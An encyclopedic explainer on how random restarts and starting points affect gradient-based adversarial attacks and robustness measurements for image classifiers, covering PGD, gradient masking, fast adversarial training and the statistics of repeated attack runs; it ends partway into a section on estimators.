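# Random restarts and starting points in the search for adversarial examples

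## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and why the starting point matters

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a cat correctly, but labels it a dog after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. Researchers look for such inputs to measure a model's robustness, and most of them use a local search. The search starts near the original image, follows the gradient of a loss function upward and stops after a fixed number of steps. Where it ends depends on where it started, so an attack can fail from one starting point and succeed from another on the same image and model. A robustness figure therefore depends partly on how many starting points the evaluators tried and how they chose them.

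### The classifier and the threat model

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the logits are 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for fox, the probabilities are 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039.

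A claim of robustness means little without a description of the attacks it covers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this description a threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses much the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong class (a targeted attack). In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through them. The attacker's capability is how much they are allowed to change the image.

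That limit defines the perturbation ball, the set of all allowed versions of the image. Under the ℓ∞ distance, no pixel value may change by more than ε, so the ball is a box. Under the ℓ2 distance, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, which permits a large change to a few pixels or a small one to many. The two differ a good deal in practice. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8, on the usual 0 to 255 scale, stays inside an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 8 × √3,072, or about 443.

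Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of limit matches real threats poorly, but they think a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions. They add that few plausible attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. The same reasoning applies to restarts, because the threat model normally doesn't limit their number, which instead reflects the evaluator's computing budget.

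### The attack as an optimization problem

The attacker wants a point in the ball where the classifier errs. Error itself makes a poor guide for a search, because it is either 0 or 1 and has no slope to follow. Attacks therefore maximize a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that tends to rise as the model approaches a mistake. In the notation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, the problem is

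maximize L(g(z), c) over all valid images z with d(x, z) ≤ ε,

where g(z) is the list of logits, c the correct class and d the chosen distance. The commonest choice for L is the cross-entropy, −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Another is the margin loss, the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, which is above zero exactly when the model errs.

Cross-entropy has no such exact threshold. If the loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the model must be right. With ten classes, a loss above −ln 0.1, about 2.30, guarantees an error, because some other class must then have more than a tenth of the probability. Between these values, the model may be right or wrong. For example, a three-class model might assign probabilities of 0.40 to the correct class and 0.30 to each of the others at one point, giving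 a loss of 0.92 and a right answer. At another point in the same ball, it might assign 0.45 to the correct class and 0.55 and 0 to the others, giving a lower loss of 0.80 but a wrong answer. An attack that found the true maximum of the cross-entropy could therefore miss an adversarial example. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) illustrates this mismatch with a three-class, single-layer network.

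The standard method for climbing the loss is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test of robustness. (The attack ascends; the name comes from descending the negative loss.) For the ℓ∞ ball each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ).

Here xₜ is the current image, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the ball or the valid pixel range to the nearest allowed value.

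In this example of one step, three pixels have original values of 120, 200 and 3, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The run starts at 127, 197 and 1, where the gradient is 0.004, −0.9 and −0.02. The step uses only the gradient's signs, so each pixel moves by exactly 2, the first up and the other two down, giving 129, 195 and −1. The first pixel is now 9 above its original value, so the projection returns it to 128. The second is within bounds. The third is below the minimum pixel value of 0, so it returns to 0. The next step starts from 128, 195 and 0. In an ℓ2 attack, the step follows the gradient's actual direction instead of its signs, and if the whole change is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

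The step size and number of steps also limit how far a run can move from its starting point. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues allowed ε = 0.3 and trained against attacks with 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel can then move by at most 0.4 in a run, but the ball is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts at one edge cannot reach the opposite edge, whatever the gradient.

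### Local maxima

If the loss were a concave function of the image, every uphill path would lead to the same maximum value, and the starting point would affect only how long the search took. The loss of a neural network is not guaranteed to be concave. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. The logits of such a network are linear within each small region of the input space, and their slope changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off. The loss can therefore have many local maxima, which are higher than all nearby points but may be far lower than another peak in the ball. Researchers call the problem nonconvex, although the property missing from a maximization problem is, strictly speaking, concavity.

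A one-dimensional example shows the consequence. Suppose an attack may change an image along only one direction, by an amount δ between −8 and 8, and the margin loss along that line consists of four straight pieces. The loss rises from −3 at δ = −8 to −1 at δ = −4, falls to −3 at δ = 2, rises to +1 at δ = 6 and falls to −1 at δ = 8. It has two peaks, and the model errs only near the right-hand one, for δ between 5 and 7.

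If PGD starts at the original image, δ = 0, with a step size of 1, it follows the slope left and reaches −4 after four steps. The loss there is −1, and the model still classifies the image correctly. The run then oscillates around that point, so more steps would not help. A run that starts at δ = 3 instead takes three steps right to the peak at 6, which is an adversarial example. Every start to the right of 2, or three-eighths of the interval, leads to success. Picking values of δ at random, without following the slope, would succeed only one time in eight.

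For real images, which have thousands of dimensions, the importance of the starting point depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues found many distinct maxima of the loss within each ball. They were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dropped along the line between them. But for their networks the maxima all had similar values, so one start worked about as well as another. The starting point mattered more for an MNIST model that Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. The model's training had included a penalty on differences between the logits of pairs of clean images, and for some digits PGD reached a loss high enough to guarantee an error only from a good starting point.

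### Restarts and robust accuracy

A restart is one complete run of an attack from a new starting point, so K restarts means K runs in total. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly and that no attempted attack causes it to misclassify. An image therefore counts only if every run fails, as *ME-Net* (2019) states for its own evaluation with random restarts.

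Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. One PGD run breaks 40 of them and a second breaks 42, with 37 images in common. Separately, the runs give accuracies of 50% and 48%, but together they break 45 images, so robust accuracy is 45%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count, and current work often follows it. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) used three random starts of 20 steps each and kept the worst result for every example. Some authors instead report the lowest score of any whole run, which would be 48% here. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) does this by taking the minimum success rate over five restarts. This test is weaker because it misses cases that only the other runs broke.

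True robust accuracy is the share of test examples for which no point in the ball causes an error. A run that finds such an error proves that the example is not robust, but a failed run doesn't prove that it is, since the search may have missed an adversarial example. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and Mosbach and colleagues warn that the bound can be arbitrarily loose. Adding runs can only lower the measurement or leave it unchanged, provided the evaluators keep the results of earlier runs. If two evaluations use separate random starts, the one with more restarts can still report higher robust accuracy. How fast the measurement falls as runs are added depends on the chance p that one run breaks a given image, since K independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ.

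Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that the error in an attack-based estimate always makes the model look more robust than it is. In ordinary test accuracy, by contrast, sampling errors go both ways and average out. They call the gap between a model's true adversarial risk and the risk that a particular attack measures the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

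For some networks, an exact search can find the true robust accuracy, not just the upper bound that an attack gives. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) assigned an on-off variable to each ReLU unit whose state the allowed changes could flip, then used a solver on the resulting problem. For one MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest, so its true robust accuracy was 95.62%. Their method also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they studied. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that such proofs are often infeasible even for networks of modest size, which is why most evaluations rely only on the upper bound.

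Classifiers with built-in randomness can give different answers to the same image, so repeated queries will eventually produce a mistake, even on an unaltered photograph. Unless an evaluation corrects for this, a fall in accuracy over many restarts may have nothing to do with the starting points. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes this problem for its own defense and addresses it by estimating the probability of a correct prediction.

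The word "restart" has a different meaning in Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size and is part of Croce and Hein's AutoAttack suite. At fixed points in the run, it checks whether at least three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss and whether the best value so far has stopped improving. If progress is poor, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. Croce and Hein call this a restart from the best point, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses that description. This restart happens within a single run and narrows the search to one neighbourhood, whereas a random restart abandons the old position and may land on the slope of another peak. Auto-PGD explores early in the run, with first steps of length 2ε, the full width of the ball.

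### Gradient masking

Random restarts help when an attack gets stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss, but sometimes the gradient itself is useless. Under gradient masking, a model's gradients are uninformative to an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Rounding can cause masking. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer stores it as zero. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient had vanished for almost every pixel value. Dividing all the model's logits by a constant did not change its answers,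 but it restored the gradient and let PGD find many more errors. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same kind of zero gradient in networks that read marks on voting ballots.

How much restarts help depends on the kind of gradient masking. On a jagged loss surface, like the one that *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots for a randomized defense, each new start may begin on a better slope. Where the gradient is exactly zero, PGD does not move at all, so K restarts amount to K random guesses, and adding more hardly lowers the measured accuracy. Accuracy that holds up under extra restarts is therefore only weak evidence against a flat surface, though it is reasonable evidence against a jagged one. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* takes such a result as an indication that masking was absent.

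Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking that do not depend on restarts, among them one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and random sampling that finds errors where gradient attacks find none. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed with a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a model can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs.

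## Random starting points inside the perturbation ball

On a deterministic model, PGD takes the same path every time it starts from the clean image, so restarts need different starting points. The simplest way to get them is to add random noise to the image. *Rethinking Classifier and Adversarial Attack* (2022) notes that attacks differ in where they start. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε, and the basic iterative method, which takes several smaller steps, both start at the clean image. PGD starts at a random point nearby, as does FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error.

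### How to draw a start

PGD under an ℓ∞ limit usually starts from uniform noise. The attacker adds a separate random number, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, to each of the image's d values. A corner start instead moves every value by exactly ε, up or down at random. Some attacks do the same with a smaller step. For example, R+FGSM in the *Torchattacks* library (2020) draws a normally distributed number for each pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves the value by a chosen amount in that direction.

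An ℓ2 ball of radius r needs a different procedure. The attacker draws d independent normal numbers and divides the whole list by its ℓ2 length, which gives a uniformly random direction. Multiplying by r gives a uniform draw from the surface of the ball. Multiplying by r·U^(1/d), where U is uniform between 0 and 1, gives a uniform draw from the interior. The exponent is needed because the volume of a ball grows with the dth power of its radius. Without it, half of the starts would lie within r/2 of the clean image. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the choice between surface and interior hardly matters, since half of the interior draws lie in the outermost 0.023% of the radius. The attacker could instead draw points from the box around the ball and discard those outside the ball, but this keeps only about one point in 400 in ten dimensions and practically none in 3,072.

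Clipping to valid pixel values distorts all of these distributions. If a pixel value is 3 on the 0 to 255 scale and ε = 8, uniform noise takes it to somewhere between −5 and 11. Clipping then sets the 31% of draws that fall below 0 to 0. A fully black pixel stays unchanged in half of the draws and brightens by ε/4 on average across all draws. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* adds uniform noise and then clips to generate its starts. An attacker who wants an even spread can draw directly from the permitted values, here 0 to 11. The two methods differ most on images with large black or white areas, such as MNIST digits.

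### How far apart the starts are

These distances are for a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, ignoring clipping. A uniform draw between −ε and ε has a mean square of ε²/3. For an image with d values, the squared length of the noise is therefore about dε²/3, so a random start lies about ε√(d/3), or 1.00, from the clean image. The squared difference between two independent starts averages 2ε²/3 per value, so they are about ε√(2d/3), or 1.42, apart. This distance varies little because it sums over so many values, and about 95% of pairs are between 1.39 and 1.45 apart.

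Two random corners differ by 2ε in about half of their coordinates, so they are about ε√(2d) apart. Opposite corners differ in every coordinate, and their distance of 2ε√d, or 3.48, is the largest possible in the box.

| Start | ℓ2 distance from the clean image | ℓ2 distance between two starts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform noise in the box | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Random corner | 1.74 | 2.46 |
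| Surface of an ℓ2 ball of radius r | r | 1.41r |

### How little the noise changes the output

Although uniform starts are far apart as images, the model may give almost the same output for all of them. Suppose that a model output, such as the margin between two logits, is close to linear within the ball and has gradient g. A change δ then shifts the output by about the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, and under uniform noise the positive and negative products largely cancel. Each product has variance gᵢ²ε²/3, and the variances add, so the shift has a standard deviation of about ε‖g‖₂/√3, where ‖g‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of the gradient.

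A sign step of size ε gives every δᵢ the same sign as gᵢ, so nothing cancels and the shift is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This is √3‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ times the standard deviation of the shift under uniform noise. If the gradient's entries resemble draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is about √(2d/π), or 44, and the whole factor is about 77. The factor would be 96 if all the entries had the same size, and only 1.7 if the output depended on a single pixel value. Random corners produce somewhat larger shifts than uniform noise, with a standard deviation of ε‖g‖₂, but in the normal case the shift from a sign step is still about 44 times that.

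If a full sign step would cut the correct class's lead by 7.7 logits, a uniform random start typically changes the lead by about 0.1, in either direction. Even if a tenth of the sign step were enough to cause an error, uniform noise alone would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing one.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than adversarial changes by a factor of order √d, where d is the input dimension. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended the comparison to other distances, including ℓ∞, and to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the image. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured how much the logits of a robust CIFAR-10 model differ between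 starting points. They were on average only 0.38 apart for uniform starts, against 6.41 for output-diversified initialization, which chooses starts by their effect on the logits.

Random restarts can help even when the outputs at different starting points are similar, because a local search follows the gradient, and the gradient can differ between two points with the same output. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures this difference with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a uniform random point in the box. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, so a random start leaves the first sign step unchanged. A value near 0 means they are almost perpendicular, so different starts can send the search in quite different directions. Random restarts should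 therefore help most on models with low alignment.

### When the start stops mattering

A long enough PGD run can end at the same point regardless of where it starts. Suppose the gradient for a given pixel keeps the same sign throughout a run of T steps of size α. The pixel then reaches the edge of the box it is moving toward if it started within Tα of that edge. From a uniform start, a share Tα/(2ε) of such pixels reach the edge, or all of them once Tα is at least 2ε. With ε = 8 and α = 2, seven steps bring 87.5% of them to the edge and eight steps bring all of them. If every pixel behaves this way, all runs of eight or more steps finish at the same corner. The MNIST attack of Mądry and colleagues is too short for this and would bring only two-thirds of the pixels to the edge.

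Extra steps don't bring runs together if the gradient's signs depend on the starting point. Two runs that begin on the slopes of different peaks stay apart however many steps they take, as in the one-dimensional example with peaks at −4 and 6.

In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), the starting point made almost no difference to average robust accuracy, which was 43.2% after seven-step PGD from random starts and 43.27% from clean images. On a robust ResNet-18, a common small image network, the average change per pixel fell from 0.0167 in the first step to 0.0032 in the seventh, so the runs had largely settled. But these averages don't show how much an evaluator would gain by combining the runs image by image.

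### Where the clean image is a dead end

Some attacks maximize the difference between the model's outputs for the changed image and the clean one. TRADES, a training method that penalizes this difference, uses such an attack. The difference has its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so if the measure of difference is smooth, its gradient there is also zero, and a PGD run that starts at the clean image never moves.

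A very small random start solves this problem. The TRADES-style attack in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) begins by adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel value. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a length of about 0.055, roughly an eighteenth that of uniform noise with ε = 8/255. This is enough for PGD because its sign steps are the same size however small the gradient is.

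The noise δ also determines the direction of PGD's first step. Close to the clean image, the loss is approximately ½δᵀHδ and its gradient is approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Replacing δ with −δ reverses the gradient, so PGD's first step goes in the opposite direction.

### Random starts in single-step attacks

The starting point matters especially in a one-step attack, since no later step can correct a bad first direction. Researchers care about one-step attacks mainly because of adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. Training needs new examples for every batch of images, and a single gradient step produces them with much less computation than a full PGD run.

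A random start can expose a failure of training on single-step attacks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues studied an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had earlier trained this way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It misclassified 22.0% of clean images and only 26.6% after a single-step attack with ε = 16/256. When they used half of ε for a random corner start and the other half for the gradient step, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps from the clean image raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better against this model than a gradient step. The model's gradients were large enough to use, and on average larger than those of an undefended network, but the loss curved so sharply around the clean images that the gradient there was a poor guide to the rest of the ball.

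The random start improved the attack but did not at first improve adversarial training. An MNIST model that Tramèr and colleagues trained on their randomized attack correctly classified more than 90% of that attack's examples, but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) got much better results by drawing the starting point uniformly from the whole box. They trained CIFAR-10 models with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. The rows below differ only in the starting point and step size of the training attack.

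| Start of the training attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Change computed for the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.37% |
| Uniform noise | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Uniform noise | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Uniform noise | 16/255 | 0.00% |

Training took about 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD training with the same general speed-ups took 69 minutes and gave 50.69%. The zeros come from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD suddenly collapses partway through training, although the model still withstands the single-step attack it trains on.

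Their explanation was that training examples need to cover the whole ball. An FGSM step from the clean image moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, and Tramèr's attack moves each value by either 0 or ε, so neither trains the model on changes in between. On MNIST, Tramèr's version gave an average robust accuracy of 34.58% over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. A uniform start with a full step gave 86.21%, with a standard deviation below one point.

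Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training a model with ten-step PGD and moving every finished example to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. This removed all intermediate perturbation values from training, yet the model's robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. The training examples therefore did not need to cover the ball for the model to become robust.

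They proposed instead that a random start helps by making the changes smaller. Suppose that a pixel starts at a uniform point between −ε and ε, takes a step of size ε and returns to the box if it leaves it. Half of the pixels end at the edge, and the other half end evenly spread between no change and the edge. The mean squared change is ½ε² + ½(ε²/3), or two-thirds of ε², whereas FGSM from the clean image gives the full ε². For a general step size α up to 2ε, the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel is

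√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) ).

With the step of 10/255 that Wong and colleagues recommended, this comes to about 7/255. FGSM treats the loss as linear, which is more accurate for smaller changes. The formula also fits the last row of the table, where training failed. A step of 2ε moves every pixel to the edge, so the change has its full size again.

If the size of the perturbation is what matters, a smaller step from the clean image should work as well as a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a step of 7/255 and no randomness and got 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full step from the clean image. All three figures are for models whose training stopped before any collapse. They also found that the random start raised the largest radius at which training worked from ε = 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was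 still zero. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss.

### What later work changed

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) soon provided a counterexample to the size explanation. Its method draws noise from a box twice as wide as the perturbation ball, takes a step of size ε and does not project the result back into the ball. If the gradient's signs are independent of the noise, the typical change per pixel is 1.53ε, compared with 0.89ε for Wong's method. Training this way still avoided catastrophic overfitting, and it matched or surpassed GradAlign with a third of the computation.

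de Jorge and colleagues trace part of the improvement to the missing projection. In Wong's method, a pixel that starts near the edge loses most of its step when it returns to the box. For a step of 1.25ε in a constant direction, the average pixel moves only 0.86ε, so the projection removes almost a third of the step and leaves a result closer to pure noise. Without it, the whole step counts. This freedom exists only in training, because a point outside the ball does not count as an adversarial example when someone measures robust accuracy.

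Other researchers questioned whether the start needed to be random, or whether it was the real cause of success at all:

- *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used FGSM from the clean image and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness collapsed. The model recovered each time and ended up robust, while training with random starts alone failed after about 15,000 batches.
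- *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) masked some of the pixels instead of adding noise. A fixed mask for each image, the same throughout training, was enough to help stabilize it.
- *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. The method it proposes, FGSM-PGI, builds each start from earlier adversarial changes.

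*Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* (2020) argues more broadly that random starts smooth the loss by averaging it over nearby points. It treats the size explanation as a special case, because a nearly linear loss is also smooth.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty training methods with the same network and settings, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, training with FGSM from the clean image reached 37.28%. This did not fall to zero because they kept the best version of each model from training. Wong's uniform start averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs. The wider noise of de Jorge and colleagues gave 47.77% and varied by only 0.41 points, for almost the same training time. FGSM-PGI reached 49.89%, close to the 50.49% of PGD training with weight averaging, in well under half the time.

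In the most recent explanation, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) looks for the cause in the model's weights. Pan saved a model every 100 batches while training it with FGSM started from the clean image. Between two checkpoints, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, so minimizing it did little to push the weights back. The running average stayed robust throughout the collapse.

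Pan argues that changing the starting point or the attack helps but does not explain why training collapses. Pan resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops. The reset prevented collapse in every run of a method that otherwise collapsed in half its runs, but it does not work for plain FGSM training. The method still starts each attack at a random corner of a ball with half the perturbation radius, as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2017.

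Pan's experiments also show that a short attack can make a model look more robust than it is. After the collapse, robust accuracy was 86% under PGD with three steps of 2/255, although ten-step PGD broke the model. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the radius of the ball and far less than its width.

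## The statistics of repeated attempts

If one run breaks an image with probability p, K independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The expected robust accuracy after K restarts is the average of this quantity over the test images:

R(K) = E[(1 − p)ᴷ].

Images that the model gets wrong without any attack have p = 1, so they add no survivors. Suppose a test set of 1,000 images contains 400 with p = 0.9, 60 with p = 0.1, 40 with p = 0.01 and 500 with p = 0. The table gives the expected number of survivors in each group.

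| Restarts | p = 0.9 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0 | Expected robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 39.6 | 500 | 63.4% |
| 10 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 36.2 | 500 | 55.7% |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 500 | 51.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 500 | 50.0% |

The variation between images matters a great deal. The average p is 0.366, and if every image had that value, ten restarts would leave robust accuracy at only 1.0%.

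The expected gain from one more restart is R(K) − R(K+1) = E[p(1 − p)ᴷ]. This is never negative, so expected robust accuracy never rises. The expected gain also never grows, because it shrinks by E[p²(1 − p)ᴷ] from one restart to the next. In the example, the first run breaks 366 images on average, the second another 42, the eleventh about 2.5 and the 101st about 0.15, or about one image every seven restarts. A later run may still, by luck, break more new images than the one before it. After ten restarts, the measured accuracy in the example has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points.

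Later runs are as strong as the first, but they gain less because earlier runs have already succeeded on the easy images. Sozou and Hartshorne (2012), in *Time to Pregnancy*, use the same formula for couples trying to conceive, with p as the chance of success in each monthly cycle. Each couple's chance stays constant in their model. In one population, where 5% of couples can never conceive, the average chance of conceiving in the next cycle still falls from 36% at the start to 6% among couples who have tried for 12 cycles without success.

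Their populations also show that a ranking can depend on the number of attempts. In the population just described, 36.4% of couples conceive in the first cycle and 90.6% within 12. In another, where only 1% are sterile and the rest are more alike in fertility, 33.0% conceive in the first cycle and 97.3% within 12. If these were two image classifiers under attack, the second would look more robust after one restart, when the attack would have failed on 67.0% of its images against 63.6% for the first. It would look much less robust after 12 restarts, when those shares would be 2.7% and 9.4%.

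As K grows, R(K) approaches the share of images with p = 0. This share can still exceed true robust accuracy, because p depends on the attack, which may never reach an adversarial example that exists in the perturbation ball. If this is true of 20 of the 500 images with p = 0 in the example, true robust accuracy is 48.0%, but no number of restarts will bring the measurement below 50.0%. When starts are drawn from the whole ball, p may in principle be positive for such images, since a start can land on an adversarial example by chance, but that chance can be too small to matter.

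### How many restarts are enough

To keep the chance of missing a breakable image at or below δ, an evaluator needs (1 − p)ᴷ ≤ δ, or

K ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

| Chance per run, p | Restarts for 95% confidence | Restarts for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If each restart succeeds independently with a small probability p, the number of restarts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is close to 3/p. Carlini and colleagues illustrate with an extreme case why random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. By the formula, a 95% chance would take about three billion trials. Changing the attack to raise p from 0.001 to 0.01 helps as much as a tenfold increase in computing power.

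The table applies to one image at a time. After 299 restarts, an average of about two of the 40 images with p = 0.01 would remain unbroken, and it would take 663 restarts to be 95% confident of breaking all 40. An evaluator who wants only the overall percentage can usually stop sooner, since two images in 1,000 change it by 0.2 percentage points.

In practice p is unknown, and the evaluator has to estimate it from the failures. If K runs have all failed, the 95% upper confidence limit for p is 1 − 0.05^(1/K), or roughly 3/K, an approximation called the rule of three. The limit is 0.26 after ten failures and 0.03 after 100.

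A Bayesian calculation gives a single estimate instead of a limit. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), a framework for judging how thoroughly software has been tested, describes the classical version, Laplace's rule of succession. The rule initially treats all values of p as equally likely. After n runs without a failure, the chance that the next run produces one is 1/(n + 2). For restarts, this gives an 8.3% chance that the next one succeeds after ten unsuccessful ones.

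That figure is far too high for the 1,000-image example. An image in that example that has survived ten restarts has only a 0.44% chance of breaking on the eleventh, because about 90% of the survivors have p = 0. Laplace's rule does not account for a large group of unbreakable images or use the results from the rest of the test set. Böhme criticizes such estimates in software testing on similar grounds and proposes using the pattern of discoveries across the whole program.

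### Why the decline can be slow

In the example, the smallest nonzero p is 0.01. Once only the images with that p and the unbreakable ones remain, the distance to the 50% limit halves every 69 restarts. The decline is much slower if the test set contains images with p at every scale down to zero.

A Beta distribution can describe such a set. It covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Near zero its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so a smaller α means more images that the attack breaks only very rarely. The average of (1 − p)ᴷ then has an exact form:

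R(K) = β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+K−1)/(α+β+K−1).

van Eekelen, Putter and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the beta‐geometric model with landmarking for dynamic prediction*, use this model to predict time to pregnancy. In it, the average chance of success among those who have failed K times is α/(α + β + K). Laplace's rule is the case α = β = 1.

For large K, R(K) approximately follows a power law, a constant times K^(−α). Each image's chance of survival falls exponentially with K, but the images that survive K restarts are mostly those with p below about 1/K. Under a Beta distribution, the share of images with p this small is proportional to K^(−α).

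Let p be the probability that a single restart finds an adversarial example for a given image. Suppose p = 0 for half of the images and follows a Beta distribution with α = β = ½ for the other half. Expected robust accuracy is then 75.0%, 58.8%, 52.8% and 50.9% after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 restarts. Each halving of the remaining distance to 50% takes about four times as many total restarts. A curve that looks flat between 100 and 110 restarts may therefore fall further after many more.

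A power law cannot continue indefinitely on a finite test set, because some image has the smallest nonzero p, and the decline becomes exponential once the other breakable images are gone. The curve is also little help in predicting where it will end. Van Eekelen and colleagues add a share of couples who can never conceive to their model and estimate it from the data, but they warn that the Beta model may be sensitive to a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape.

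Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate the number of species in a place from a sample of individuals. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) shows that very rare species affect the curve of discoveries only through their total abundance, so quite different communities can produce indistinguishable curves. Similarly, 100 restarts would break an expected 0.40 images in a group of 40 with p = 0.0001, and 0.38 in a group of four with p = 0.001. But on a test set of 1,000 images, the first group would eventually lower robust accuracy by 4.0 percentage points and the second by 0.4.

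### Estimating the curve from completed runs

The ecological comparison also provides useful estimators. Each restart corresponds to one day's catch, and each image corresponds to a species that the catch may or may not include. Böhme applies this model to software tests in which a single input can exercise many parts of a program. The estimators below require the evaluator to run every restart on every image, including images that an earlier run has already broken.

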